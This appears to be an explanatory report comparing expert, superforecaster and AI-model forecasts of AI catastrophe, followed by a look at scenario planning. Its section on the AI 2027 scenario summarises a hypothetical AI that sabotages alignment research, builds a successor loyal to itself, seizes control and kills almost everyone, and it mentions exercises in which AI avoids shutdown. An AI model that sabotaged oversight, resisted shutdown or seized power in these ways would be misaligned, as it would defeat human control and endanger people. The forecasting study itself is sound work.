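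The most severe level did include one lasting harm, "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", which Saeri and colleagues suggest might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. But experts gave a single answer for the whole level, so nobody can tell how much of their 10% or 20% was for a lasting dictatorship and how much for a $100 billion loss. The survey is useful for comparing kinds of AI risk, as intended, but is a poor source for the probability of irreversible collapse.

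### Forecasts by AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), launched on 11 September, publishes forecasts by AI models. It uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with at most one per family. The first four were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Every week, each model does its own web research, then submits probabilities with a short explanation and a list of its main sources.

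AIRO reports the median of the four models' answers, which is the average of the middle two. On 10 September, the median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The figures for 2050 and 2100 are between two and three times those of the LEAP experts. For 2050, the models' answers ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Since the middle two average 6%, both must be between 4.5% and 7.5%, so the three models other than Opus 5 roughly agreed.

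The models also make conditional forecasts. Each one first forecasts the highest score that any AI model will have on the Epoch index six months later, then estimates the risks if the score is higher or lower than expected. When each model assumed moderately faster progress, with a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That would take the overall figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

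AIRO's great advantage is that it can repeat hundreds of questions every week, which would tire human forecasters. The institute also notes that an AI model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026, though that benchmark does not cover catastrophes. The four models' forecasts are not independent of one another or of people's views, because the models come from only two companies and their web searches can find the same expert surveys and news reports. A rise in the weekly forecast could therefore come from a dangerous new AI ability or only from a week of alarming headlines.

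AIRO includes a question about AI-enabled human disempowerment, which is closer to irreversibility than any death toll, but its headline figures are for deaths. The headline question requires AI to be the "proximate cause" of those deaths. If an AI-driven cyberattack started a nuclear war, a judge might decide that the war, not AI, caused the deaths.

Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers a question that does include permanence, and that the 1,321 AI researchers had already answered. It was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The median model answered 10%. The middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of researchers.

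The agreement among Kauk's models is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent forecasters would be. The models had no access to the web, but their training data probably contained the question and published answers to it, and 18% mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and warns that AI systems may give people the impression of a consensus that does not exist.

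More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest price to 13.2% at the highest. Longer reasoning hardly changed the models' best guesses but raised the upper end of their ranges by a few percentage points. More capable models may understand the danger better, or they may have absorbed more of what worried people have written. Kauk suggests testing this by training models without the published estimates.

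### The results side by side

The table gives medians, except for the Delphi study, which reported means. The last column shows whether an event must be permanent for the forecast to come true.

| Event and threshold | Respondents | Date | Probability | Permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe: at least 10% of humanity dies within five years | AI experts, 2022 tournament | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.35%; 5%; 12% | No |
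| Same | Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.01%; 0.73%; 2.13% | No |
| Same | LEAP experts, 2026 | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.3%; 2%; 5% | No |
| Same, with slow AI progress | LEAP experts, 2026 | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.08%; 1%; 2% | No |
| Same, with rapid AI progress | LEAP experts, 2026 | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 1%; 5%; 10% | No |
| AI catastrophe: at least 10% of humanity dies | Four AI models (AIRO), 2026 | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.47%; 6%; 12.3% | No |
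| AI extinction: population below 5,000 | AI experts, 2022 tournament | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.02%; 1.1%; 3% | Almost certainly |
| Same | Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.0001%; 0.03%; 0.38% | Almost certainly |
| Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 AI researchers | None | 5% | Yes |
| Same | 241 AI models, Kauk | None | 10% | Yes |
| Catastrophic harm: over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable damage | 272 experts, Saeri and colleagues | Late 2030 | At least 10% for each of 18 risks | No |
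| Major harm event: at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | LEAP experts; superforecasters; public | 2050 | 62%; 70%; 35% | No |
| At least four of the ten largest economies authoritarian, with rapid AI progress | LEAP experts, 2026 | 2040 | About 25% | No |

Only the extinction and disempowerment rows give direct estimates of the chance of an irreversible outcome. The extinction question is narrower because it excludes permanent collapse and any loss of control that leaves people alive. The disempowerment question, which researchers answered, covers more of these outcomes but does not explain what "similarly permanent" means. It also has no deadline, so a researcher who answered 5% might have been thinking of the next 20 years or the next thousand.

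The catastrophe rows still help because they cap the probability of one route to an irreversible outcome. If the LEAP experts are right that an AI catastrophe has a 2% chance by 2050, the chance of permanent ruin through such a catastrophe is at most 2%. It is about 0.5% if a quarter of AI catastrophes cause permanent ruin, which is the ratio implied by the 2022 experts' medians. The chance of disempowerment without mass death would be added to that.

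### Higher estimates from people who build AI

In September 2026, many people outside the field first learned that some AI researchers expected much worse. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

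Hubinger's estimate is at least five times the LEAP experts' 2%, even though it is for a worse event and an earlier date. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at only 5%. Differences in wording can't explain a gap this large. Near-term forecasts differ even more. Christiano gave irreversible loss of control a 4% chance within a year, and a day later AIRO's models gave an AI catastrophe a 0.01% chance, 400 times lower. Both forecasts can be reasonable only if humans could lose control well before many people died, or without mass death at all.

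Some other famous estimates are harder to compare because reports change which outcome the number refers to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The institute's announcement of AIRO describes this as a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. Things could go very badly without human extinction, so these are different forecasts.

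Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to create modern AI, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, but told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess". Scribner quotes him alongside Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher who has given 99.99%, and Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, who considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Axios notes that people inside an AI company can use 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Such a figure may therefore mean "I have no idea, but I can't rule it out" rather than a calculated one-in-ten chance.

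Public estimates are probably more extreme than opinion in the field. A researcher who says 0.5% rarely makes the news, and people who think AI is very dangerous are more likely to choose a career in preventing the danger. Those who work at leading AI companies may also have better evidence, since they can study models before the public sees them. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a high estimate comes from that evidence and how much from the beliefs that led the person to take the job.

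At least one in 20 of the 1,321 AI researchers gave extinction or permanent disempowerment a probability of 70% or more. High estimates are therefore not confined to a few company employees, even though the medians are low.

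## How can anyone tell whose long-range forecasts to trust?

AI company insiders, outside experts and superforecasters give very different probabilities of an AI catastrophe, and nobody can wait until 2100 to see who was right. So researchers have looked for earlier evidence in forecasters' records on questions whose answers are now known, in debates between people who disagree, and in how well forecasters predict one another's answers.

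### The first results from the 2022 tournament

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these outcomes with the forecasts. AI had improved faster than either group expected, and the superforecasters had underestimated its progress more.

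| Result that AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
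| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

The rapid improvement of language models explains all four results, so their combined evidence is probably closer to that of a single result, which favours the experts' forecasts by between 2 and 4 to 1. If the results were independent, multiplying their four ratios would give about 65 to 1.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. The experts may therefore have forecast AI better partly because they expected fast technological progress in general, which happened to be right about AI.

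Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

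The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change would miss every catastrophe, so a high score on these questions is weak evidence of an ability to foresee one.

The institute also looked for a link between participants' accuracy and their views on long-range risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so the results don't show that better forecasters were either more or less worried. But luck could hide a modest link. If luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in scores on 38 questions, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and concern would appear as about 0.1 (0.2 × √0.25), which is hard to distinguish from zero even with all 169 participants.

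The results weaken one reason for the superforecasters' low catastrophe estimates, their doubt that advanced AI would arrive soon. But correcting that mistake would not make the groups agree, since their median probabilities of extinction by 2100 still differed sixfold when they assumed AGI by 2070. None of the resolved questions tested the remaining disputes, such as whether advanced AI would turn against people or whether society could stop it.

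There is little evidence about longer forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues note that in one large comparison of superforecasters with other participants, questions were open for an average of only 214 days. They also cite work by Tetlock and others on forecasts over 25 years. In that work, experts still beat simple extrapolation from base rates on at least some types of question, but their forecasts were much less accurate than those covering two years or less.

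More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99 ÷ 0.91), and neither would show how dangerous AGI is.

### Eight weeks of argument

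Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the two sides had not spent enough time on each other's arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

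Participants debated in an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise the other person's view and look for questions that might change their minds. The sceptics could also question AI risk specialists from organisations such as DeepMind.

The median sceptic's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments contributed little to that fall. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. By the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2%, and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%.

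Each side could summarise most of the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain their disagreement. Holding on to one's views in such exchanges is also fairly normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents. About 34% said their beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

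The two sides also disagreed about less extreme outcomes, so their dispute is about more than whether a few people in remote places would survive. One side's median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 32%, and the other's was 1%.

The sceptics and the concerned participants agreed much more about the distant future. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned a 40% chance, that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or reduce average well-being below 4 out of 10 within the next thousand years. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future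 by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

If the risk were constant and reached 30% in a thousand years, it would be about 2.7% by 2100, more than 20 times the sceptics' estimate for existential catastrophe. The sceptics must therefore expect the risk to grow later, or most of the harm to fall short of existential catastrophe. Their thousand-year answers don't show which, because the question includes harms that society could recover from, such as a halved population or a miserable century. Forecasters can therefore agree on 30% to 40% without agreeing on the risk of irreversible harm.

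### Slow change and long arguments

The sceptics expected slow change and the concerned participants expected a sharp break because the two sides used different reference classes. The resolved tournament questions give each side some support. Expecting slow change worked well for hydrogen and carbon capture but badly for AI benchmarks.

The two sides also disagreed about arguments with several steps. The sceptics thought many things would have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct by 2100: people would have to build extremely capable AI, its goals would have to be incompatible with human survival, every safeguard would have to fail, and the AI would have to kill even people who were hard to reach. The concerned participants argued that survival also depended on many things, including a solution to alignment and restraint by competing companies. This was the only major argument the sceptics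 left out when they summarised the concerned participants' case.

Some readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the concerned participants trusted long arguments too readily. One asked whether they reasoned this way about most subjects or might be making a special exception for AI. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the record. That explains why the concerned participants rely on theory, but it does not make the theory more reliable. A third reader argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against the concerned participants' argument.

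That objection would be stronger if the people who were not persuaded had a good record on similar questions, but their record comes mostly from short-range questions, where breaks with the past are rare. The institute suggests studying whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast more or less accurately. This would provide better evidence than either side has now.

### How much is a crux worth?

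If argument doesn't settle a disagreement, forecasters can still say in advance which events, or cruxes, would change their minds. A good crux must be reasonably likely to change a forecaster's view, and the size of the change also matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* gives the example of a participant who puts the chance of AI doom at 3% whether or not a cyberattack kills or injures at least 100 people before 2030. The attack has no value as a crux for this participant, though it would matter for other reasons.

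Rosenberg and colleagues describe two typical cruxes, one for a concerned forecaster and one for a sceptic. The cruxes are different events, but each has a 20% chance of happening.

| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of existential catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| If the event happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| If it does not happen | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Average size of the change | 7.5 percentage points | 0.9 percentage points |

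For the concerned forecaster, the event would be good news. There is a 20% chance that their estimate falls by 18.8 points and an 80% chance that it rises by 4.7, so the average size of the change is

0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7 = 7.5 points

The falls and rises cancel out on average, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. This must be true of any consistent forecaster, since someone who expected the news to raise their estimate on average should raise it today.

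The sceptic's average change is much smaller in percentage points, but the sceptic starts at only 1%. To compare people with such different views, researchers can measure a crux against an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. A standard measure of the uncertainty in a probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A 25% forecast has an uncertainty of 0.811 bits. After the concerned forecaster learns whether the event happened, the uncertainty averages 0.2 × H(6.2%) + 0.8 × H(29.7%) = 0.769 bits. An oracle would remove all 0.811 bits, so the crux is about 5% as informative as an oracle. By the same calculation, the sceptic's crux is about 9% as informative. At least half the participants on each side had a question that was about this informative.

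An alarming event can be a weak crux if a forecaster thinks it very unlikely. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview, Karger says the sceptics gave about a 1% chance that an independent group would find AI able to replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. That finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. This is a tenfold increase, but because they consider the finding so unlikely, it contributes only about 0.009 percentage points to the average change they expect.

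This was still the best question for bringing the two sides together. For a typical pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to reduce the gap between their estimates from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by about 5%. The expected reduction is small partly because two people who give an event the same chance should expect no reduction at all, provided the concerned one will remain more worried whatever happens. They can expect the gap to shrink only if they disagree about how likely the event is, so that each expects the evidence to favour their own side.

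Several cruxes together might do more, but the study did not ask how participants would react to combinations of events.

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for better forecasting questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their estimates of AI extinction risk, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their own estimates of that risk. For comparison, they did the same for ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

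Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular platform questions (p = 0.025). The best interview question was whether, by 2050, AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. It provided 6.3% of the information an oracle would, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. Another strong question was whether, by 2030, AI systems would take important powers away from people in some country, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year.

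These questions are unusually relevant to irreversibility because they ask about lasting harm or society's response to it. But eight people made the ratings, often very quickly, and all of them were fairly sceptical that AI would cause human extinction. The popular questions were also easy to beat, since nobody had written them to be informative about extinction. The study measured how people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how they actually change them when the events happen. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this as the questions begin to resolve in 2030.

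### Scoring forecasters against one another

For questions that will not resolve in time, Karger and colleagues proposed intersubjective scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. The 2022 tournament used a version of it, reciprocal scoring. If m is the median forecast of another group and r is a participant's prediction of it, a simple penalty is

(r − m)²

The idea is that careful people with the same evidence should reach similar conclusions. If two groups can't coordinate, each may best predict the other's forecast by studying the question as thoroughly as the other group will. This gives participants a reason to work hard on a question about 2100, and the organisers can pay them within months.

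The method may reward conformity. Suppose a forecaster privately believes that the risk is 10% but expects the group's median to be 1%. If the median is indeed 1%, the forecaster receives a penalty of 0.0081 for answering 10% and no penalty for answering 1%, even if the true risk is 10%. If everyone in the group repeated the same number from a famous survey, they would all score perfectly without having thought about AI.

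Organisers can reduce this pressure by asking for two numbers, as the tournament did. A dissenter can then report a belief of 10% and separately predict that the group's median will be 1%. But the score still depends only on the prediction, so people who score well understand the group but may not understand the risk.

The value of a good reciprocal score therefore depends on whether the group is right. Researchers could test this on questions that resolve in a few years by checking whether the people who best predicted the group's forecasts were also the most accurate. If they were, that would support using the method for longer-range forecasts, though the whole group could still be wrong about events unlike any it has seen.

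Outside tournaments, people also treat their peers' opinions as evidence. In the 2023 project, one of the most informative cruxes for each side was whether its own members would change their minds by 2030. Relying on that makes sense if those members will have learned something new, but not if each is waiting for the others to change their minds first.

### Are AI forecasters more reliable?

AI systems now forecast short-range events about as well as the best people. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters still had a clear lead on the institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, with a Brier score of 0.081 versus 0.101 for the best model (lower is better). In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had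 closed the gap. The leading one, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models that search for information and forecast separately.

ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Dataset questions cover figures such as share prices and economic statistics, and suit systems that can quickly look up a lot of data. Market questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and often require judgement about one-off events. Cassi's system was the first model to rank above the median superforecast on market questions.

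The superforecasters' scores date from 2024, however, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, though they normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its objection is reasonable. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

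Good Judgment also points out that forecasters on ForecastBench could see the market's current price, and that an earlier model, GPT-4.5, nearly copied it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found none that demonstrably beat the price they had been shown. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. People and AI may therefore both owe much of their accuracy on these questions to the market. Forecasters can't rely on a market price for extinction, because a bet on it could never pay out.

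Metaculus has also compared professional forecasters with AI systems, using new questions that both groups answer. In the second quarter of 2025, the best AI team trailed the professionals by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap was 0.26 points by summer 2026, far too small to distinguish from chance. People still took the top four individual places. The best AI systems and the best people have therefore been close in two tests with different questions and different human opponents.

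The questions in these tests resolve quickly. In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus used 297 questions about events between January and May. Forecasters can usually consult recent figures or similar past cases for such questions, and developers can improve their systems by studying errors from a few weeks earlier. A question about irreversible disruption by 2100 has no close precedents, and developers can't quickly learn from their mistakes on it.

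News may also mislead AI forecasters when they have little other evidence. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked 2025 models the same questions with and without short news extracts. The extracts often helped with finance and sport but worsened forecasts about technology and entertainment. One model correctly doubted that US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, then changed its answer after reading headlines that such a rise was likely. The study had only 25 questions per subject, and newer models may make this mistake less often. The problem still matters for the Automated AI Risk Outlook, whose models search the web every week for evidence about events that have never happened.

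AI systems might nevertheless reason well about unfamiliar dangers. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reverses that judgement, partly because AI can now solve important open problems in mathematics and so is not limited to repeating what people already know. However, developers cannot reward a model for correct forecasts about 2100 as they can for correct proofs, which a computer can check as soon as they are finished.

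## What do scenarios add to probabilities?

Even an accurate forecast can leave out what a planner most needs to know. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) retells a story from a 1996 book by Kees van der Heijden, a leading writer on scenario planning. Strategists at a large mainframe manufacturer had carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but had not thought seriously about what form that power would take. An exactly correct total would not have shown whether customers would want mainframes or laptops and games consoles.

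Someone who accepts the LEAP experts' 2% probability of AI catastrophe by 2050 still doesn't know which services would fail first, who would notice, or what people would need to repair them. A scenario, a detailed account of one way the future could go, can help with those questions even if nobody knows how likely that future is.

### How scenario analysis works

According to *Grasping the Future*, the process starts with a decision, such as whether to expand a product or where to position a company. Planners then look for the driving forces that will affect the result. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) notes that the technique Pierre Wack developed at the oil company Shell in the 1970s has become the default for consultants. Planners choose two forces that are both important and uncertain, take two extremes of each, and combine them into four contrasting futures. For each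 future, they work out how the world could get there, what it would mean for the decision, and which early signs would show that events were heading that way.

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute applied this method to AI and added forecasts. They built four scenarios for 2030 around two uncertainties: how quickly AI would advance, and whether companies and countries would cooperate. About 20 specialists and professional forecasters named early signs of each scenario, and the organisers turned the most important ones into forecasting questions. For example, forecasters put the chance that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 at 51% or 68%, depending on policy towards computer hardware. Only five or six people answered a typical question, so the difference is a rough guide at best.

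In *Scenarios, Strategy, and the Strategy Process*, van der Heijden compares scenario planning to wind-tunnel testing. Engineers test a model aircraft in several kinds of airflow because it has to fly in all of them, and planners can test a strategy against several futures for the same reason. He rejects giving each future a probability and choosing the strategy with the best average outcome, because he considers probabilities for unique events "untestable, arbitrary, and meaningless".

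That goes too far for short-range questions, since tournaments have tested probabilities for many one-off events and found some forecasters much better than others. It is closer to the truth for an irreversible disruption. But scenario planners still have to make some judgments about likelihood. Van der Heijden himself notes that few organisations would plan for a worldwide nuclear war, although it is possible. A planner who keeps only practical business assumptions could leave out the tail risks that matter most here.

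### *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the arrival of superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland explains how the team combined models with judgement. They forecast computing power early and put the numbers directly into the story. For the AI's goals, they listed several hypotheses and chose the one they thought most likely. Their models of when advanced AI would arrive came later and mostly served to explain their reasoning, because moving the story to another year would have required a lot of rewriting.

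The scenario also drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments, companies and AI systems. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes the current version, which takes 8 to 14 players about four hours. It starts at the point in the scenario, April 2027, when an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. In some games the AI follows human intentions, in others it does not, and a few have ended in a third world war. The games can reveal moves that the scenario's authors had not considered, but the share of games that end badly is not an estimate of how likely a bad outcome is, because the organisers choose the starting point.

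In the story, AI systems speed up AI research until, by the end of 2027, they are far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Staff at the leading company find signs that its AI is sabotaging alignment research. A committee of officials and executives must then decide whether to slow down, with China only a few months behind.

The story has two endings. If the committee votes to continue, the AI designs a successor loyal to itself, and both countries hand over more and more of their economies and governments to AI. In 2030, AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. If the committee votes to slow down, the company switches to a safer design and humans survive, though its researchers have had too little time to be sure the design works.

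In the first ending, recovery becomes impossible long before the deaths that most forecasting questions count. Lifland puts the point of no return in late 2027, but life looks fairly normal for another two years while the AI builds robots and factories that can run without people.

The authors also tried to write an ending in which a slowdown lasts long enough to solve a harder version of the alignment problem, but they could not find a believable way for governments to agree to it. Their attempt shows that an advocate of a long pause would have to explain how governments could reach such an agreement, which a single probability of catastrophe would not show. It doesn't prove that an agreement is impossible.

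### The dispute over the models

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), by a computational physicist writing under a pseudonym, is the most detailed criticism. It concerns the forecast of when AI could do an AI company's programming far faster and more cheaply than people. One of the forecast's two models extrapolates METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, based on the time the task takes a human.

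The starting point was 15 minutes, with a first doubling after 4.5 months. In one version, which the authors gave a probability of about 40%, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all future doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches infinity after 45 months, wherever it starts. Even an AI that could do only a nanosecond of human work in 2025 would pass any threshold within those 45 months. Such a curve might be a fair approximation over a short period, but the authors had little evidence for choosing it. titotal also drew six curves that each arguably fit the data, given a plausible reason to ignore some of the points. Five reached superhuman coding at dates ranging from mid-2026 to 2035, and the sixth never reached it.

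Lifland accepted some of these points and revised the model, but still thinks such modelling is worthwhile. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response that praises titotal's work, gives one reason to agree. Its author had already run the published code with the probability of the disputed curve set to about zero, and readers can't change an assumption that way when a forecaster offers only an unexplained hunch.

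The criticism seriously weakens the claim that the data pointed to 2027. It does much less to weaken the account of what would happen if such an AI arrived, because the theft, the vote and the handover of power do not depend on the shape of the curve.

### Later, then sharply earlier

The year in the title *AI 2027* was Kokotajlo's modal year, the single most likely one, and the median was 2028, but many readers took the title as a confident prediction. Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five futures would be slower. Several newspapers later exaggerated how much the authors' forecasts had changed by comparing the old mode with new medians, as AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) points out.

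The table shows when the two main forecasters expected AI to become at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 dates are approximate, because AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says only that both medians moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
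| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had again moved slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave such AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They all also expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

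The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, which put events five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4%.

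Updating a forecast on strong evidence is good practice, but a surprise this large suggests that the model's earlier range was too narrow. The new evidence is also imprecise, since METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. A twofold speed-up with an 80% share for AI gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7, and the same calculation for METR's range gives 1.2 to 2.4. The authors posted the update quickly because they considered it urgent, and they have not yet worked out why their model was wrong.

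### Accurate dates and useful stories

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, scored the first months of the story. They found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the 85% they had predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. Most of their descriptions of AI agents, for example as impressive but unreliable assistants, held up.

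These results are useful evidence about the pace of AI progress, but almost none about whether an AI would deceive its developers or whether a committee would vote to slow down. An accurate early date in a scenario is also weak evidence that its later events will happen. One story from the 2023 workshop has OpenAI developing GPT-5 in mid-2025, which was about right. In the story, terrorists then use a similar model in 2026 to blackmail politicians, which leads the world towards a treaty limiting AI training. Neither the blackmail nor the move towards a treaty has happened.

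Judging a scenario's usefulness requires finding out whether people made better plans after reading it. A company that protected its models from theft because of *AI 2027* could benefit even if every date in the story was wrong. There is little evidence so far about whether readers planned better. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks, but visits don't show whether anyone prepared. *AI 2027* offered $2,500 for good alternative scenarios, and Lifland was disappointed by how few high-quality ones appeared. The method depends on the contrast between different futures, which readers lose when only one story is widely read.

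### Why a detailed story seems too likely

Lifland says that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. That helps a writer reach people, but it can distort their judgement of probability.

Adding a detail to a story never makes it more probable, since P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A). People often judge otherwise, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

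Professional forecasters made a similar mistake about world events. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of analysts for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The typical answers were 0.14% and 0.47%. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, so the two events together seemed more than three times as likely as the suspension alone, though they can't be more likely.

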